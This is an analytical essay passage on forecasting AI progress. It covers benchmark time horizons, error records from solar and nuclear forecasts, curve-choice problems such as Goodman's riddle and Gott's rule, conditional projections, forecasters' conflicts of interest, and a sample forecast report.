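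### Solar power and trends that were supposed to flatten

Writers who doubt that AI progress is about to level off often cite solar power. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had 1,419 gigawatts by the end of 2023, as The Economist recounted in 2024. The IEA kept raising the starting point in its outlooks but still projected that yearly installations would hardly grow. According to the analyst Nat Bullard, installations over most of the 2010s typically exceeded the agency's five-year forecasts by 235%.

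The IEA defends these projections as scenarios. The main ones assumed that governments would keep to existing or announced policies, and governments did more. But a projection that misses in the same direction year after year has a faulty assumption, and the IEA could have seen that by about the third miss. Forecasters who predict a slowdown in AI should check whether their own misses all fall in the same direction. So should anyone tempted to refit the logistic curve of Ge and colleagues with a later inflection point each time the frontier passes the curve's ceiling.

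The solar record is much weaker evidence that exponentials continue. Capacity grew from 23 to 244 gigawatts in about six and a half years, doubling about every 23 months. If that pace had continued, the world would have had around 3,700 gigawatts by the end of 2023, 2.6 times the true figure. Instead, growth slowed to a doubling roughly every three years. The IEA's path, if it rose at a constant percentage rate, implied about 110 gigawatts for the same date, too low by a factor of 13, so the exponential was a much better forecast over those years despite its large error by the end.

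Solar power is famous partly because it grew faster than forecast. Nuclear capacity grew quickly in the 1970s and 1980s and then barely rose for three decades, so people who had extrapolated its early growth predicted too much. A fair estimate of how often fast growth flattens would need a list of technologies chosen before anyone knew how each one turned out.

### How far ahead the record reaches

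The small backtest roughly indicates how far off forecast dates may be. The average miss was 0.7 doublings at six months and 1.7 at a year, excluding March 2024, when the past data showed almost no growth. Including March 2024 raises the averages to 1.2 and 2.5. At 3.6 months per doubling, the error is about three or four months on a six-month forecast and six to nine months on a one-year forecast.

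In November, the projected crossing of 167 hours on tasks like METR's was seven months away, in June 2027, so an error of about four months in either direction would be ordinary. The projected crossing of 2,000 hours, in July 2028, was 20 months away. If errors keep growing in proportion to how far ahead the forecast looks, a typical one would be 10 to 15 months. Either error could be larger. Forecasts can also go wrong over short periods, as when the AI Futures Model did not predict a speed-up that arrived within three months.

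Almost no forecasts that look more than two years ahead can be scored yet. METR introduced its measure in March 2025, and its forecast range for a one-month horizon, late 2028 to early 2031, hasn't come due, although at the present pace AI would reach that level more than a year before the range begins. The *Rosetta Stone* backtest covered a single year. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Benchmarks also saturate so quickly that the one used for a longer forecast may no longer be usable when the forecast falls due.

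Cotra questions whether differences between long time horizons mean much, because people usually split a month-long software project into parts that several of them can work on at once. If agents can do the same, a system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any length, and the difference between a one-month and a six-month horizon would mean little. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring how long a whole team would take instead. A forecast for 2029 stated in hours of one person's work might therefore use a unit that nobody still measures by that date.

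For dates that far out, a forecaster has to use an error record from elsewhere. Farmer and Lafond checked their random-walk formula against thousands of past forecasts for their 53 technologies, some made 20 years ahead, so its wide ranges have at least been tested against real outcomes over long periods.

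## Keeping the forecast neutral

An error record from solar panels and other technologies can show how wide a range of dates should be. It can't show whether AI progress will level off or speed up, and a forecast for 2030 has to assume something about that. Whether such a forecast is neutral depends on what the word means:

- **It uses no definition of AGI.** This is fully achievable, because anyone can check a level such as a 167-hour time horizon without one.
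- **It assumes nothing about ceilings or self-acceleration.** This is impossible, strictly speaking, because every curve implies something about both. Over about a year, though, the assumption hardly affects the date.
- **The forecaster has no stake in the answer.** Few people who know the subject well can claim this. Most have worked with AI developers or have public predictions to defend, but they can disclose that and let others rerun the numbers.
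- **The presentation favours no policy.** A forecaster can easily leave out recommendations, but emphasis is harder to avoid. "Possibly as early as March 2027" and "possibly not until May 2028" can describe the same range and push readers in opposite directions.

### The argument that a forecast must take a side

The case against the second kind of neutrality has three premises and a conclusion:

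1. Any finite set of measurements fits many curves, which later part.
2. The measurements can't choose between those curves by themselves, so the forecaster needs an assumption about what produces the progress.
3. Beyond the data, the assumptions that matter are the ones people dispute when they argue about AGI.
4. A long-range forecast therefore takes a side in that dispute, even if it never mentions AGI.

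#### Green emeralds and straight lines

Nelson Goodman gave the first premise its most general form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are then both green and grue. The evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colours for an emerald first examined after that date.

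Whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words a language treats as basic. Speakers of a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (the same idea with the colours swapped) would need a date to define "green", just as we need one to define "grue".

Forecasters can plot AI progress on any of several scales, and the choice determines which kind of growth appears as a straight line. If *h* is the time horizon, exponential growth is a straight line when log *h* is plotted against time. Logistic growth with a ceiling of *L* is a straight line on a plot of log(h/(L − h)). If each doubling takes 92% as long as the one before, the straight line appears on a plot of h^(−0.12). Assuming that the trend continues unchanged therefore gives three different forecasts, depending on the scale.

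Goodman answered that people prefer "green" because they have used it in many more past predictions. That favors the logarithmic scale, which forecasters have long used for computer chips and falling costs. But this standard describes how people choose and doesn't guarantee that they choose correctly.

On its own, Goodman's riddle is too broad an objection, because it applies equally to a forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow. The first premise matters for AI because people have serious reasons to expect each of the rival curves, whereas nobody has a reason to expect blue emeralds.

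#### What simplicity can do

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober give a good reply to the second premise in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). They argue, without assuming that the world is simple, that data can support one form of curve over another. They rely on the result behind the AIC score, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike's method for estimating how much accuracy a curve loses when its extra adjustable numbers fit noise. Because of this loss, a simpler curve can predict better even when it fits the old data slightly worse.

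In AI forecasting, Akaike's estimate applies only to new data from the same process over the same range, such as another model from 2025. It doesn't cover a model from 2030, which is outside that range and might come from a process that has changed.

The other limit is a puzzle that Forster and Sober raised themselves. If a logistic is fitted to METR's horizons and its ceiling and inflection point are then written as fixed numbers, the result is a "family" containing one curve with nothing left to adjust. It fits as well as before and gets no penalty for complexity, so it beats every curve that has adjustable numbers. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* proposes comparing only models that one has a positive reason to consider, independently of the current data. That seems right, but the reason then has to come from knowledge of how AI improves, which was the second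 premise.

#### The disputes behind the curves

The third premise matches the disagreements that Sarma and colleagues identify among AGI forecasters. They call these disagreements cruxes, meaning questions whose answers change the forecast date.

| Disputed question | What the answer decides in a fitted forecast |
|---|---|
| Will scaling up present methods be enough for AGI? | Whether the curve has a ceiling, and how soon it matters |
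| How fast will AI improve once it can do AI research? | Whether doublings get shorter |
| How fast will capable AI spread through the economy? | The deployment delay |

Developers may run out of good public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032. People who think AI-generated data can replace it have less reason to expect progress to level off. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, and from whether the resulting models also improve on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

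The choice of tasks can also build a view on AGI into a forecast. Erdil cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of tasks that language models could affect, assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and applied a cost saving of about 15%. He thereby assumed that AI would gain almost no new abilities in a decade, although his estimate looks cautious.

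The premise is still slightly too strong. Someone can expect exponential growth on software tasks and also think AGI is far away, because other abilities may lag. A long-range forecast requires a view on ceilings and self-acceleration, but not necessarily on AGI itself. This conclusion is narrower than the argument's, but it still rules out the second kind of neutrality at long range.

### How far ahead the curve hardly matters

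The best reply to the argument is to forecast only a short way ahead. The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. In the accelerating curve, each doubling takes 92% as long as the one before, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

| Months ahead | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 131 hours | 527 hours | 2,800 hours | 22,600 hours |
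| Exponential | 127 hours | 403 hours | 1,280 hours | 4,060 hours |
| Logistic | 117 hours | 296 hours | 571 hours | 809 hours |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 1.1 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 28 |

METR's intervals have typically run from half the estimate to double it, a fourfold range. The curves differ by less than a factor of four for about 17 months. Raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 10,000 hours extends this to only 21 months.

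The same is true of dates when we vary one choice at a time and hold the others at 40 hours, 3.6 months and an exponential.

| Choice varied | Effect on the date for 167 hours | Effect on the date for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon, from 20 to 80 hours | 7 months | 7 months |
| Doubling time, from 3.6 to 5.5 months | 4 months | 11 months |
| Curve, from accelerating to logistic | 1 month | From April 2028 to never |

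In the forecast of when AI can do a month of work, the disputed assumption moves the date by one month, while ordinary measurement error moves it by seven months, so people who disagree completely about AGI could accept the forecast.

The reply assumes that no ceiling lies just above the present frontier. With a ceiling of 200 hours, AI reaches 167 hours in March 2028 instead of June 2027, and with a ceiling of 100 hours it never does. Ge and colleagues fitted a curve with a similarly close ceiling, and AI passed that ceiling within months. One failure doesn't show that the next such forecast will fail, so someone with a reason to expect a nearby ceiling should be able to enter a rival forecast that includes one.

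### A default for complete ignorance

A forecaster who knows nothing about the process behind a trend can perhaps still make a reasonable assumption about how long it will last. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposes using Lindy's law, which says that on average a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the era of scaling up AI models from 2019, so in May 2026 it was seven years old, and the default forecast is another seven years. He gives a 22% chance that it will end within two years.

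That figure follows from a rule which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993:

1. Assume that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
2. If the trend ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine years in total, so more than 7/9 of its life has already passed.
3. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%.

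By the same reasoning, the chance of lasting another seven years is exactly half, so the median remaining life is seven years. The mean is infinite because the rule puts so much probability on very long lives. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, instead takes the law to be about the mean. If the mean remaining life equals the present age, the chance of surviving from seven years to nine is (7/9)², or 60%, so the chance of ending within two years is 40%. The median remaining life falls to 2.9 years. Knowing only the present age isn't enough to determine which version to use.

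The start date matters even more:

| Trend, with its age in May 2026 | Ends within two years, median version | Mean version |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, since 1956 (70 years) | 3% | 5% |
| Scaling, since 2019 (7 years) | 22% | 40% |
| Reasoning models, since September 2024 (1.7 years) | 54% | 79% |

Alexander also says that the median wait until a mysterious trend *changes shape* should equal the time since its last change. Epoch AI found that growth sped up in 2024, so the last row is the right one under that wording. The next change could be another speed-up, so none of these figures is the probability of a plateau.

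Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, makes the more basic objection that Gott's reasoning works only for something whose age is unknown. Once someone knows the age, the prediction depends on how long such things usually last. A 12-year-old dog, for example, doesn't have a 50% chance of reaching 24. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. For each of the six that were over ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not reach twice its age. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died, so Caves would have won every bet.

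Caves still accepts the rule for things with no identifiable time scale. AI progress has several, including how long data centres take to build and when the supply of text might run out. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better, and offers the rule only as a default for people who reject models of it. He uses it to put the burden of proof on anyone who is sure that AI will never reach some level. It does that well, but it can't give a neutral probability, because the argument about ceilings becomes one about start dates.

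### Projections that depend on stated conditions

A forecaster can also project what would happen under a stated assumption without predicting that the assumption will hold. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does this every year. CBO (2026) projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036 "if laws governing taxes and spending generally remained unchanged". Congress is likely to change some of those laws within ten years, and CBO (2021) states that the baseline "is not a forecast of future budgetary outcomes". *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* calls the baseline a "neutral benchmark" because Congress can measure any proposed law against it.

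Even here, deciding what counts as "unchanged" requires judgement. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a nonprofit, points out in *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline* that CBO doesn't simply assume that Congress passes no more laws. For example, CBO assumes that the government will keep spending after it reaches the legal limit on its debt.

The problem is worse for AI forecasters because no statute defines their baseline. "If present trends continue" could mean that the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, that spending on computing power keeps growing at the same percentage rate, or that spending stays at its present level. Constant spending would sharply slow the growth of computing power. A conditional projection is therefore unclear unless the forecaster specifies which of these it assumes.

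Readers may also ignore the conditions. Official guidelines in climate science define a prediction as a description of what will probably happen and a projection as a description of what could happen. Bray (2013), in *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, cites a survey of climate scientists in which about 29% associated projections with probable developments and about 20% associated predictions with merely possible ones. We can hardly expect newspaper readers to distinguish the terms when some climate scientists don't.

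The AI Futures Project had similar trouble in January 2026. *AI 2027* was set around the year its forecasters then thought most likely. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they complain that four newspapers compared that year with a date from a newer model run with median settings. The most likely year and the median can be years apart in the same forecast, so the comparison didn't show how much the forecasters' views had changed. They admit they hadn't displayed the comparable figures prominently.

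Forecasters can also use a forecast's conditions to excuse its errors. Briggs (2014) argues in *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast* that a bad forecast comes from a flawed model, whatever its maker calls it afterwards. CBO addresses this objection when it evaluates its old spending projections. It first adjusts them for the estimated effects of later laws, then counts the remaining difference as its own error. Someone forecasting AI could do the same. If computing power grew half as fast as they assumed, they could recalculate the date with the actual growth rate and count the remaining difference as their own error, but only if they had written down the assumed rate beforehand.

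### Who makes the forecast and who reacts to it

Leaders of AI companies are among those who expect AGI within one to four years. They see unreleased models, so their views are worth hearing, but their companies also raise money on the expectation of rapid progress. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions "be independent of the organizations whose futures they are predicting."

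The measurements aren't always independent of the companies being measured either. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, and that version differed substantially from the one people could download.

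Outsiders can be free of commercial pressure but poorly informed, because the companies hold the most informative data on AI's role in research. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share such data with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. Their own review shows how difficult it has become to keep a distance from the companies, since they disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft.

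Interests can be reputational as well as financial. A researcher who has predicted a plateau for years has a reputation at stake, and a charity that warns about rapid progress may find it easier to raise money when progress looks rapid. Forecasters also share friends and sources with the people they write about, so many of them can make the same mistake.

#### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can affect the date it predicts. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly, and the industry later planned its investments around the trend. Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of rapid AI progress could likewise attract money and talent, or prompt governments to restrain developers.

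Publishing a forecast can make it inaccurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose that AI would reach some level in 24 months if nobody published a forecast, while investors expect it to take 30. For each month that a forecast falls below their expectation, they invest enough extra money to bring the real date forward by a fifth of a month. A forecast of 24 months would then be wrong, because publishing it would move the date to 22.8 months. The accurate forecast would be 22.5 months. If early forecasts instead led to restraint that delayed the date at the same rate, the accurate forecast would be 25 months.

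To correct for this, a forecaster would have to predict how investors and politicians will react, which is harder than fitting a curve. It is simpler to state the reaction as a condition, such as "if developers carry out the spending plans they had announced by December 2026". Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to answer conditional questions, because decision-makers need to know how their own choices would change the outcome. Publishing one date for continued investment and another for an agreed limit on training would help both supporters and opponents of the limit without recommending either course.

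### A working procedure

Changing only the year in which the fitted trend starts can move the forecast date for a month-long horizon by more than a year. The forecaster should therefore choose the measure, the rule for selecting models, the start year and the set of curves before the newest data arrive, and publish those choices with a date.

A neutral forecast should include every defensible combination of starting horizon, doubling time and curve. A choice is defensible if someone can give a reason for it that doesn't come from the data being fitted. The remedy for Forster and Sober's puzzle uses the same test. The sample below has 36 combinations, from three starting horizons (20, 40 and 80 hours), three doubling times and four curves. The doubling times are 3.6 months from METR's November update, 4.3 months from its January trend for models since 2023, and 5.5 months from the growth between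 Claude Opus 4.6 and the November frontier. The curves are the three in the earlier table and one in which each doubling takes 8% longer than the last.

All 36 curves reach 167 hours between March 2027 and May 2028, 30 of them by the end of 2027. Twenty-seven reach 2,000 hours between January 2028 and September 2030, and the nine with a ceiling never do. These shares aren't probabilities, because adding another slow curve would change them without providing any new evidence about AI.

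The assumptions behind a forecast should appear beside its date, because people will quote the date without them if they are in an appendix. Readers should be able to check each assumption later, such as a growth rate for computing power.

The forecaster asks someone who expects a plateau and someone who expects an explosion to choose their own values for the forecast's assumptions, runs both sets through the same calculation, and publishes the results next to the main ones. If a critic's values barely change the date, the disagreement doesn't matter at that forecast horizon. If they change it a lot, readers can see which assumption is responsible.

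One reasonable place to stop extrapolating is where the highest and lowest curves differ by a factor of four. For the curves in the earlier table, the exponential is at about 1,000 hours at that point.

If horizons on real work are 19 times shorter than on the benchmark, this limit rules out a neutral forecast for month-long tasks from a firm's own work, though it allows one for month-long test tasks. Agents would complete the real tasks half the time only when the benchmark horizon is about 3,200 hours, well past the limit, so the September 2028 date for real work depends on the disputed assumptions. A forecaster can still give a date for 40-hour real tasks, which correspond to 760 hours on the benchmark, because the exponential reaches that horizon in February 2028.

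#### A sample report

The forecaster and the two critics here are invented. The numbers come from the calculations above.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | When will an AI system on public sale have a 50% time horizon of 167 hours on METR's November 2026 tasks? |
| Choices fixed | 5 December 2026, before METR's next measurement |
| Central date | June 2027, from 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months |
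| Range | March 2027 to May 2028, across all 36 combinations |
| Main source of the range | The starting horizon, which METR's tasks measure poorly |
| Conditions | Computing power for training and experiments keeps growing at its recent rate. AI's contribution to AI research neither rises sharply nor fades. No law or agreement limits training. |
| Chance that the trend changes first | By Gott's rule, 7% if it began in 2019 and 22% if it began in September 2024 |
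| Past errors | A small backtest underestimated growth at every cut-off. An error of four months is ordinary at this distance. |
| Sceptic's version | March 2029, with a ceiling of 200 hours and a doubling time of 196 days |
| Accelerationist's version | June 2027, with each doubling taking 85% as long as the last |
| Limit of the forecast | A benchmark horizon of about 1,000 hours |
| Beyond the limit | If growth stays exponential and real work stays 19 times behind, agents complete month-long tasks from a firm's own work in September 2028. A tenth of firms use them for such tasks between September 2029 and September 2032. With a 1,000-hour ceiling, neither happens. |
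| Interests | The forecaster owns no shares in AI developers but has publicly predicted a slowdown. |
| Scoring | If a condition fails, recalculate the date with the true value and count the remaining gap as error. |
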